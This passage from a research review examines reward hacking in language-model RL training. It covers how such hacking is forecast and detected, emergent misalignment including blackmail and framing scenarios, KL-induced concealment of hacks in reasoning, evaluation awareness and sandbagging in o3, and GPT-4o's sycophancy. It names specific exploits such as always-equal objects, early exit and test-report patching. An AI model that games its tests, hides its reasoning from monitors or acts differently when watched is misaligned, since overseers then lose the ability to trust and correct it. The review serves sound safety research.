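Now suppose the batch contains several successful hacks, so that $\eta A$ is 0.1 and $\eta b$ is 0.2 for hacking. For correct answers, the values are 0 and 0.05. The hacking offset becomes 2.0 × 1.1 + 0.2 = 2.4, and the offset for correct answers becomes 0.55. Recalculating the weights gives the last row. Hacking gains 2.6 points in this step, while correct answers gain 0.2.

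The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to forecast eight recipes for the larger one. The median onset in the simulations differed from the median in real runs by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when the estimate came from five other real runs of the same recipe. The simulator also ranked the recipes more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.85 compared with 0.67 for the five real runs.

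A simulation can be more accurate than real runs because onset varies between repeats of the same recipe. This makes the median of five runs noisy, while the simulator can produce 100 runs per recipe. For one recipe with a lower learning rate, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because its runs never reached the threshold and the paper recorded their last step as the onset. Leaving that recipe out raises the errors to 12.9% and 26.9%.

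A cautious team would care most about the runs that hack early. The simulator's advantage over five real runs nearly disappeared when the researchers compared forecasts of the point by which a fifth of runs have started hacking. The simulator's loss was 0.079, against 0.083 for the real runs.

The ten small reference runs took about 133 GPU hours, less than three runs of the larger model. That total excludes the GPU time for measuring the starting shares, for which the team sampled 1,024 answers to each of 992 problems. This produced about a million answers, roughly 20 times as many as an average training run of the larger model. The measurement can be reused for every recipe that starts from the same model.

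### Rare hacks are slow, not impossible

*SimHack* found that a higher rate of hacking before training doesn't predict an earlier onset across models and recipes. A model that hacked more at the start could take much longer to reach the threshold than one that rarely hacked.

The starting rate is more informative when everything else stays the same. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect trained Llama-3.2-1B to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one word in each run.

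| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Rarer words took longer to spread, but even "Tuesday" was becoming more common. The odds of "midnight" and "forgotten" grew by about 25% per step, those of "copper" by 14% and those of "Tuesday" by less than 7%. The ordinary policy gradient predicts this slower start for rare words.

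The lowest starting rates are uncertain. All six percentages match whole numbers of stories out of 640, which would mean "Tuesday" appeared in one story and "copper" in two. A true rate anywhere from below 0.01% to almost 0.9% could plausibly produce one story in 640, so the order of the rarest words could be partly luck.

How often the grader accepts a hack also matters. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used language models as judges of math answers. Some of these judges accepted nonsense, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The team multiplied the two rates to get a pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded examples expected per step:

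$$\text{exposure}=N\,\hat p\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per step, $\hat p$ is the share that uses the pattern before RL, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step, while one with rates of 1% and 90% earns 2.3. The first should spread sooner, even though the second would look worse in a test of the judge alone.

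The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of 36 runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. When exposure doubled, exploitation began in about half the time. The patterns had collected 234 to 804 rewards by the time exploitation began. The team recorded predictions in advance for ten more runs and correctly named the first exploited pattern in nine.

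This doesn't contradict *SimHack*, because Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within the same run, so the recipe didn't vary. Exposure also predicts only the first hack. In several runs, the model later switched from the first hack to a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never produced these patterns on its own, so the researchers added them through fine-tuning before RL. Without this fine-tuning, no pattern increased rapidly within 300 steps. This kind of audit can therefore rank known flaws, but a low exposure doesn't guarantee that a longer run will stay free of reward hacking.

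### Hard problems favor hacking

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in runs on hard problems, which the original model solved about 17% of the time, but in none of the runs on easy problems, which it solved 76% of the time. In the LeetCode experiments, Wong and colleagues trained ten runs each on a hard and an easier set of problems. Hacking emerged in all ten runs on the hard set and in six on the easier set, where it began about 70 steps later. Extending the easier-set runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems made hacking less likely as well as delaying it.

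The way GRPO calculates advantages explains much of this. A hack that is the only success among eight answers has an advantage of +2.65, as any lone success would. That falls to +0.38 if six honest solutions also earn the reward, so honest solutions to the same problem remove most of the reinforcement for hacking.

Very easy tasks are not always safe. Prime Intellect ran another test in which the model had to follow writing rules and earned a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". The word appeared in half of the answers after 58 to 77 steps when the model could gradually learn to follow the rules, after 47 steps when the only rule was one it already followed perfectly, and after 38 steps when the rules were nearly impossible to follow.

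The difference probably comes from how the hacks are rewarded. In the LeetCode experiment, overwriting the tests earns no more reward than solving the problem, so it offers no advantage on problems the model already solves. Using the word "silver" earns a bonus on top of the task reward, so once the model follows the rule every time, only the bonus can still raise its reward.

In *SimHack*, training on problems in order from easy to hard led to earlier hacking than many other orders, possibly because the hardest problems came together at the end, with few honest solutions to compete with the hacks. This doesn't contradict the benefit of an easier training set, because the easy-first runs still contained all the hard problems.

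Sampling more answers per problem also made reward hacking start at an earlier step, probably because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack. But with the usual 16 problems per step, going from 16 to 64 answers per problem also raised the total from 256 to 1,024 answers per step. Hacking could therefore start at an earlier step but after more answers had been sampled.

The researchers then used the simulator to choose four problem orders meant to delay hacking. In real runs, onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, or after nearly twice as many steps. Accuracy on honest solutions before onset was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Across all eight orders, simulated and real onsets had a correlation of 0.79.

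The fitted weights also rank problems by how likely they are to spread hacking to others. In the runs with visible examples, the top-ranked problem had an answer that returned memorized outputs for three specific inputs and zero for everything else. Many more answers were genuine but flawed attempts that happened to pass the examples, yet the rarer memorized answers eventually took over. A team that sorted problems only by how often they produced suspicious answers could have fixed the wrong ones.

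### Estimating hacks too rare to see

*SimHack* needs enough sampled hacks to estimate a starting rate. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to track hacks too rare for ordinary sampling. It used importance sampling, which draws samples from a second source where the event is more common and then corrects for the difference.

The group assumed that a reasoning model usually thinks about a hack before writing it. For each problem it took the opening words of some hack-related reasoning, inserted them as the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model continue. The estimated rate over a set of problems $T$ is

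$$\hat p(E\mid T)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\frac{1}{m_t}\sum_{i=1}^{m_t}E_t(x_i)\,\frac{p_n(y_i\mid t)}{q_n(y_i\mid t)}$$

For problem $t$, $y_i$ is one of $m_t$ openings, each $n$ words long, and $x_i$ is the model's continuation. $E_t(x_i)$ is 1 if the continuation produces a working exploit and 0 otherwise. The fraction compares the opening's probability under the model, $p_n$, with its probability under the source that supplied it, $q_n$.

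Suppose the source writes a certain opening in one answer out of 10 and the model would write it in one out of 100,000. If the model exploits the flaw in 40% of its continuations of that opening, sampling 1,000 openings from the source would yield about 100 copies of it and 40 exploits. Each exploit gets a weight of 0.0001, the model's probability of writing the opening divided by the source's, so the estimated exploit rate is 0.004/1,000, or 4 in a million. Ordinary sampling would take about 250,000 answers to find one such exploit.

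The openings should lead to hacks but still resemble the model's own reasoning. EleutherAI fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits with no reasoning attached, then had the copy reason before answering. The copy's openings were more natural to the original model than those written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a fine-tuned Qwen model, and longer ones also produced more exploits.

The group tested the method on GPT-OSS-20B while fine-tuning it on exploits. It compared the estimates with rates measured by brute force:

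| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

Through checkpoint 15, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. They became reasonably accurate only when exploits were common enough to find by ordinary sampling, and even then they could exceed 100%. The measured rate at checkpoint 1 is also rough, because it is based on only a couple of exploits in about 10,000 attempts.

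The method underestimates the rate when the model reaches exploits through text the source rarely writes. If the model in the example above also hacked in 0.3% of answers after openings that the source almost never produced, the estimate would usually stay near 4 in a million, about 750 times too low. So a low estimate can't show that a run is safe.

EleutherAI used the trend in its estimates over the first few checkpoints to predict which exploit types would later exceed 10% of answers. It ranked 16 cases by how fast the estimates rose, and the six that later passed 10% all ranked above the ten that did not. The ranking was less accurate with openings from the fine-tuned Qwen model, and little better than chance with openings from Claude.

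EleutherAI itself thinks the task was too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model that was learning exploits from models that were not. The other two came from the exploit-trained model, and the method ranked them last among that model's eight exploit types, which would happen by chance one time in 28. That is encouraging, but a single RL run is harder, because all the exploits arise from the same training and some may be of a kind nobody thought to look for.

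The experiment used supervised fine-tuning instead of RL, partly because it was cheaper and gave a more predictable learning curve, and partly because the group had struggled with RL. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that hacking was harder to produce than expected, perhaps because Qwen3 models tended not to generalize it from one problem to another. The problems in that study covered 26 kinds of exploit, whereas the same trick worked on every problem in the LeetCode experiment, which may be why Qwen3-4B hacked so readily there.

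### From accidental to deliberate

EleutherAI also searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass" in answers that contained a working exploit.

| Checkpoint | Exploits examined | Share with no such word | Typical position of the first such word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 75% | 99% of the way through |
| 15 | 56 | 62.5% | 74% |
| 44 | 192 | 16.7% | 41% |

In most of the early exploits, the model seemed to be trying to solve the problem and to have triggered the flaw by accident. The 75% figure is based on only three exploits out of four, but the larger sample at checkpoint 15 supports the same conclusion. Openings full of hack-related reasoning would miss these cases, which helps explain the low estimates. A monitor that looks for bad intent in the reasoning would also miss them.

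Beigi and colleagues describe a similar progression under RL. In one example, the model returned an object that compares as equal to anything in Python, so every comparison in the tests succeeded. At step 40, its reasoning described this as a valid solution. At step 80 the reasoning was uncertain, and at step 140 it described the code as passing the tests without solving the problem.

The team tested this more systematically by showing each checkpoint a solution and asking whether it solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might get past them. Two other language models scored the replies. Scores rose first on the question about correctness, then on the one about the tests, and last on the one about exploits, all before hacking became frequent. Checkpoints with high scores but little hacking later hacked often. (The scores also tracked misaligned behavior outside coding.)

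Almost anything that rises steadily within a run would come before hacking, so the order alone is weak evidence of a cause. Beigi and colleagues therefore also removed the matching directions from the model's internal activations, and hacking fell while the model kept most of its coding ability. Questions like these are practical for monitoring because a team can ask them at every checkpoint, even if the training answers don't contain any hacks yet.

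A detector can also be trained before a model starts hacking often. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) had another language model write examples of honest and hacking solutions. They then trained a detector on GPT-OSS-20B's internal activations as it read those examples, when it still almost never hacked. After 360 RL steps, GPT-OSS-20B hacked often. In a test of 553 responses, the unchanged detector flagged every hacked answer and raised 14 false alarms, 10 of them on answers whose reasoning did discuss an exploit. The examples covered the three kinds of exploit available in training, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would handle an unexpected one.

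Using a detector as a training penalty can teach a model to avoid detection.

### Locating onset when a judge gives the score

Outside coding, there is often no second set of tests to reveal a hack. In rubric-based RL, a language model judge scores each answer against written criteria, and the policy can learn to exploit that judge's biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) made such hacking measurable by adding a known bias to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 for answers containing one feature, such as certain words or self-praise.

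Six of the eight runs developed reward hacking. The team dated its onset to the step where the bonus was clearly raising the total score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers. The team then gave several detectors the training logs without the separate bonus.

| Planted preference and task | Reference onset | Specialized agent | Claude Code with Opus | Monitor of single answers |
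|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 478 | 482 | 470 | 332 |
| Certain words, instructions | 116 | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Answer format, instructions | 301 | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| Certain words, health | 91 | 86 | 110 | missed |
| Blessings, health | 68 | 75 | 90 | missed |
| Self-praise, health | 460 | 454 | 450 | missed |

The monitor that read answers one at a time missed three runs, flagged one 53 steps late, and flagged another 146 steps early. Giving it the scores as well did not help. A single answer that ends with a blessing looks harmless, and the problem becomes visible only when nearly all answers end that way. The specialized agent could find such trends because it compared early and late answers and measured how common a suspicious feature had become.

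The reference onsets are not exact either. For the format run, different thresholds put the onset anywhere from step 301 to step 443. The agent's answer of 383 falls within that range, but Claude Code's answer of 121 is too early.

Wang and colleagues could partly explain why hacking began hundreds of steps earlier for some preferences than for others. Using the first 60 steps, before any hacking, they divided the odds that a good answer contained the feature by the same odds for a poor answer. This odds ratio was 0.53 and 0.57 in the two self-praise runs, where hacking started after step 450. It was between 0.91 and 1.09 in the three runs where hacking started by step 116. A feature that already accompanies good answers spreads along with them, as the bullet points did in the algebra example. With only six runs, the pattern could have another cause. A team can nonetheless calculate this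 ratio for any feature it suspects the judge of favoring.

The specialized agent compares late answers with early ones and then narrows the range, so it works from a log that already contains the hacking. A live monitor would have only the log up to the current step, so the agent's accuracy doesn't measure how quickly it could detect hacking during a run. The agent also placed the onset slightly or considerably too late in four of the six runs, so a checkpoint saved just before its estimate could already show reward hacking.

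## Misaligned traits measured checkpoint by checkpoint

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests may also start to behave badly in situations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Anthropic reported this in 2025 for models that learned to hack in its own training environments. An early test could use a misaligned trait as a warning only if the trait appears before hacking becomes common.

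### Teaching open models to hack

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used open models at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) to repeat Anthropic's experiment. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, ranging from 7 to 120 billion parameters. The programming problems were so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. The grading had three flaws that let a program pass without solving the problem: it could return an object that equals anything, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or add a file that changed the test report to "passed".

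The models learned about these flaws in one of two ways. In the prompted runs, the system prompt described the hacks in plain English and asked the model not to use them. In the document runs, the team first fine-tuned the model on about 70,000 synthetic news articles, blog posts and research papers that described the hacks, then left them out of the RL prompts. After this fine-tuning, the models knew about the hacks but rarely used them before RL unless a prompt encouraged it. During RL in the document runs, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

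The team started with Anthropic's six misalignment tests and dropped two. One counted answers such as "I do not have goals" as misaligned, and the other required the model to decode a cipher, which most open models couldn't do. Two of the remaining tests ask questions, and two are scenarios:

- *Monitor Disruption.* A company is about to install a system that can detect misalignment, and the model has information it could use for blackmail to stop this.
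- *Frame Colleague.* The model is a trading assistant whose role will grow if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it can invent a violation.

### How much misalignment followed

These are results for runs without a KL penalty. All four document runs learned to hack, but the prompted Olmo-7B run did not:

| Run | General questions | Alignment questions | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
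|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B, documents, seed 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo-7B, documents, seed 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo-32B, documents, seed 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo-32B, documents, seed 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |
| Olmo-7B, prompted | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo-32B, prompted | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18% | 4% |

Asking only general questions would have revealed very little misalignment. The scenarios revealed more, but their rates have wide error bars. The rates are all whole percentages, which suggests that each is based on 100 attempts. At that sample size, the 95% interval for a measured 18% runs from about 12% to 27%. The two seeds of Olmo-7B differ by more than sampling error can explain, so a single run is weak evidence about a training recipe.

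The team also reports an average for each run, ranging from 4.0% to 12.8% for the runs in the table. Each average is the sum of the four rates divided by six, apparently because the two discarded tests still count as zeros. Dividing by four would make every average 1.5 times as large.

Hacking did not cause all of this misalignment. Golechha and colleagues ran a control with the same RL but the flaws fixed. Olmo-32B trained on documents was clearly more misaligned than its control. For seed 1 of Olmo-7B, the most misaligned run in the table, the difference was less certain because the control had also drifted toward misalignment. Training on the documents had made Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B more misaligned before RL began.

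### Together with hacking, or later

Golechha and colleagues plotted hacking and misalignment over the RL steps for one Olmo-7B document run, but they don't say which curve rose first. In the other runs, they tested only a checkpoint from just after hacking peaked, so those runs can't show when misalignment began to change.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B for 24 GRPO steps on coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Their misalignment score combines the two scenarios above with eight ratings of conversations led by an automated auditor. Misalignment rose as hacking began, so in this setup it gave no advance warning of hacking. Runs that never learned to hack showed no such rise.

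Some models had first trained on documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. Nearly all of these runs were hacking after 10 to 15 steps. Misalignment then stayed flat once nearly every answer was a hack, probably because GRPO gets no training signal when every answer in a group earns the same reward. The plateau therefore doesn't show that misalignment had reached a limit, and new problems with new flaws might have raised it further.

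The hacking rate can't replace a test for misalignment either. When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that never hacked. Golechha and colleagues tried similar prompts on Olmo-7B and saw no clear benefit, although the misalignment rates were too low for a firm comparison.

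### What the KL penalty hid

With a KL penalty of 0.02, Olmo-32B still learned to hack, but its reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem just before it wrote code that cheated. In a follow-up, *Preliminary investigation* (2026), UK AISI found the same difference across three random seeds. In Qwen2.5-32B, the reasoning did not match the hack about 70% of the time without the penalty and nearly 100% of the time with it.

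The likely reason is that code that hacks the tests earns enough reward to outweigh the KL penalty. Reasoning about the hack also incurs the penalty, but adds no reward if the model can write the hack without it. Training can then remove the reasoning and keep the hack. One reader of the first AISI post deleted a released checkpoint's reasoning, and the model still hacked in all 20 samples.

Applying the penalty only to the final code cut the mismatch to about 50%. A small penalty for mismatched reasoning nearly eliminated it, but the team warns that training against a judge of the reasoning could have side effects.

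Models whose reasoning openly described the hacks were about three times as misaligned on the other tests. Reasoning about cheating may make the habit generalize more widely. The tests may also miss misalignment in models that don't write down their motives. In the follow-up, KL divergence on the reasoning was lower when the reasoning hid the hack, so a KL chart could make the less transparent run look better.

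### Hallucination before malice

Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) presented a much finer timeline in their ICLR workshop paper, *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and mathematics examples, each in normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned versions. They tested a checkpoint every two steps, for 210 to 281 checkpoints per run. GPT-4.1-mini scored hallucination (making up facts) and malice from 0 to 100.

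| Misaligned data | Medical | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | rose from step 2, peaked near 95 | rose above 60 |
| Start of malice | steps 14–16 | steps 160–186 |
| Malice score | 31 (mild) and 47 (strong) by step 20 | stayed below 0.75 |
| Loss of coherence on the malice test | 25% | under 3.5% |

Park and colleagues conclude that hallucination came 18 to 22 checkpoints (36 to 44 steps) before malice in the medical runs. But the first rises they report are only six to seven checkpoints (12 to 14 steps) apart. The larger figure may compare later points on the two curves. A team that had to act before malice appeared would have only the shorter interval.

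Hallucination also gave a false alarm in mathematics, where it rose but no meaningful malice followed. A team could treat a rise in hallucination as a reason to look more closely, but could not predict from it what they would find. The loss of coherence in the medical runs also complicates the results, because a judge may score confused answers as malicious. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that after 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written data, some models gave answers that were both less coherent and more misaligned, even when the data was harmless.

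These traits may not appear in the same order under RL, because Park and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning makes every token in the examples more likely, even tokens the model would almost never have written. Misaligned medical examples can therefore teach false claims directly from the first step. RL reinforces only what the model samples, and a coding reward doesn't directly teach false medical claims.

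Wang and colleagues found that removing safety training from the starting model made little difference to emergent misalignment under supervised fine-tuning of GPT-4o. Under RL with o3-mini, however, the versions without safety training became substantially more misaligned. They suggest that the starting model's behavior matters more when the model learns from its own answers.

The same paper describes an internal signal that may be more specific than hallucination. A feature in GPT-4o's activations, which the team calls the "toxic persona", was stronger in all the models with emergent misalignment. It rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while tests still showed 0% misalignment. The tests first detected misalignment when 25% to 75% of the examples were bad. These results compare models trained on different mixtures, so they don't show how many steps of warning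 the feature would give within one run.

### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined checkpoints from part of the RL training for o3's capabilities, before any safety training. Metagaming means reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. OpenAI used a language model to flag such reasoning in the chains of thought. On alignment tests, the share of samples mentioning that the task might be an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. On capability tests, this share stayed at zero, although overall metagaming rose on both kinds of test.

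OpenAI doesn't give step numbers, so it's unclear whether the rise happened in the first tens of steps. Terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" were rare at early checkpoints, but later became more common and more often referred to outside oversight. Researchers found these terms only after extensive manual review, so a keyword list built from early checkpoints would probably have missed them.

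Longer reasoning does not explain the increase. In a test where the model could falsify safety logs, metagaming rose steadily while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same. The model also became no better at telling tests from real use when asked directly, so it seems to have just become more inclined to raise the subject.

Unlike in the AISI runs, successful reward hacks stayed very rare in training as this change occurred. The model also showed no sign of the malicious personas seen in emergent misalignment. In a test about falsifying a survey on power-seeking, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended close to where it began. More reasoning about graders therefore didn't predict more misaligned behavior.

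Training may still change what good behavior depends on. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this without relying on the model's written reasoning. They fine-tuned two copies of each o3 checkpoint on opposite sets of synthetic documents. The first copy's documents describe a grader that rewards a certain feature and a developer who prefers its opposite. The second copy's documents swap these preferences. The "grader gap" is the share of the first copy's outputs that show the feature, minus the second copy's share. For example, if the feature is a certain way of writing loops, and the first copy uses it in 80% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points toward the grader's preference. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero.

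The gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while gaps between other authorities, such as the user and the developer, stayed small. Højmark and colleagues then used honesty as the feature. The early checkpoint was about equally honest in both copies, but the late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. An ordinary honesty test could give both checkpoints the same score.

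### When the model recognizes the test

Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of cases when it suspects nothing and in 5% when it suspects a test. If the share of evaluation cases in which it suspects a test rises from 2% to 20.6% to 90% over three checkpoints, the measured rate of misbehavior falls from 29.5% to 24.9% to 7.5%. The model would appear to improve steadily even though its behavior outside tests hadn't changed.

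There is some evidence that suspicion has this effect. Golechha and colleagues told a misaligned Olmo-32B that it was in an evaluation, and this reduced misalignment more than telling it to act ethically did. But they tested only two models with small samples, and the same message slightly increased misalignment in the other.

*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* tracked such suspicion through a public model's training. Remarks about being tested were almost absent after pretraining and became common during supervised fine-tuning, whose example answers contained many of them. They dropped sharply after DPO and rose again during RLVR. Between RLVR steps 50 and 2,300, their frequency fluctuated but grew about 1.5-fold on average. In this model, the rise under RL was so slow that monitoring only the first tens of steps would have revealed little of it.

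The direct effect on safety scores may be small so far. A study by Goodfire and AISI, which the OLMo analysis builds on, found such remarks in about 3 to 6% of answers. Models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those answers than in others. Even at the top of both ranges, this would raise the overall refusal rate by only about one point.

But counting remarks about testing can miss awareness that the model doesn't express. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) partly distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones by reading the internal activations of six models. The strength of this signal barely predicted whether a model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19. In Olmo3-32B, remarks about testing did not drop after DPO, so the trend depends on the prompts and the judge.

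Montoya, Haskins and Adams show in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that a model can keep behaving differently in tests even after mentions of testing are removed from its reasoning. They trained coding models to use type hints, which label the kind of data a variable holds, more often in tests than in deployment. After they eliminated all detectable mentions of testing from the reasoning, the gap in type hint use was still 7.0 points in one model and 65.3 in another.

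In o3, misaligned actions in the log test fell from 95.2% at the late RL checkpoint to 0.7% at release, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI also can't yet tell here whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or stopped writing down its reasoning about oversight.

### Why a clean checkpoint can mislead

An early result can be accurate but still be a poor guide to later checkpoints. In Jose and Stastny's runs, a test before hacking began would have missed the misalignment that came with it. Their document-trained models also gave reassuring answers before RL, describing hacking as compatible with good behavior even when challenged. After RL, however, these models were more misaligned than hacking models that had not seen the documents. Final scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 over four runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 over five runs without them.

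A checkpoint can also show little hacking because it was saved during a temporary dip. In several long AISI runs, including one with Olmo-32B, the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to nearly zero, and it then learned to hack again more reliably.

A low rate of misaligned actions can still rise during later safety training. In a test that gave o3 a reason to underperform on purpose, the rate rose from 1.7% at the late RL checkpoint to 10.8% in the released model. With only 100 attempts, a team could easily measure anything from 0% to 5% at the earlier checkpoint.

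## Style shifts in ChatGPT that were found after release

Researchers could follow the changes in the previous sections because they had the checkpoints and knew roughly what to look for. OpenAI has twice released ChatGPT models with style changes that its own tests had missed. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then the default model, flatter its users. From November 2025, newer models mentioned goblins more and more often.

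### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on April 24 and finished the next day. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

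The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including better use of feedback and memory. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first post on the subject, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

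OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model on stored prompts, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which compare ratings and usage between a small group of users trying the new version and everyone else. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy that could confirm this. It went ahead with the release because users liked the model.

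*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a more specific warning. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. OpenAI, however, wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests.

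The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because both measured how much users liked the answers. If people tend to give flattering answers a thumbs-up, they will probably also prefer a flattering model in an A/B test. The expert testers were a more independent check, and they disagreed with the metrics.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with personality, deception or reliability block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

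### How separate changes can add up

Suppose a user is wrong, and the main reward for correcting them is 1 point higher than for agreeing. A company is considering three changes, each of which shifts the balance 0.4 points toward agreement. Correction still leads by 0.6 points with any one change and by 0.2 with any two. With all three, agreement leads by 0.2 points, and training starts to push the model toward agreeing. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this reversal.

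Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when such a push increases agreement. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user's false belief. If training reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, the share changes by

$$p_\beta-p=\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1-m_0)$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over agreeing answers, $m_0$ is the same average over the other answers, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. Here $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of optimization, so a larger $\beta$ means a weaker KL penalty. For small $\beta$, the sign depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. The factor $p(1-p)$ means that the share barely moves on questions where the model almost always corrects the user.

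Stronger optimization can reverse the direction of an early shift. Suppose half of the answers agree with the user and the other half correct the user. Nine in ten agreeing answers earn a reward of 0, and the tenth is so flattering that it earns 3, for an average of 0.3. Corrections always earn 0.5. At $\beta=0.2$, the share of agreeing answers falls slightly, from 50% to 49.5%. With stronger optimization, at $\beta=1$, it rises to 64% because the few high rewards dominate. A check early in training could therefore show sycophancy falling even if it would rise later.

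Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that rewards commonly scored agreement higher on some prompts, and that these gaps changed the models' behavior. A team can look for such gaps before training by collecting prompts in which the user is mistaken, sampling answers from the current model, and scoring them with the full mixture of rewards it plans to use. The average scores show which way behavior would first shift, and the highest scores show whether stronger optimization might reverse that shift. OpenAI has not published this comparison for GPT-4o.

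### The restored version was also sycophantic

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI employees called the withdrawn version HH and its replacement GG, which had been released in late March. After the complaints about HH, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI still made GG the default again because going back further would have meant losing GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

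The investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases occurred over months and across several versions, so they don't measure the effect of any one update. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating.

A rollback removes only what changed after the restored checkpoint. If a habit has grown over several releases, a team that compares each version only with the one before it will find each acceptable, and may restore a version that already has the problem.

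### Goblins, with and without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a less harmful habit with a better-documented cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI found the increases after a safety researcher came across a few uses of the words and asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. The increases did not seem alarming at the time.

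Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that they were concentrated in one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, Nerdy, whose system prompt asked for a playful and wise mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

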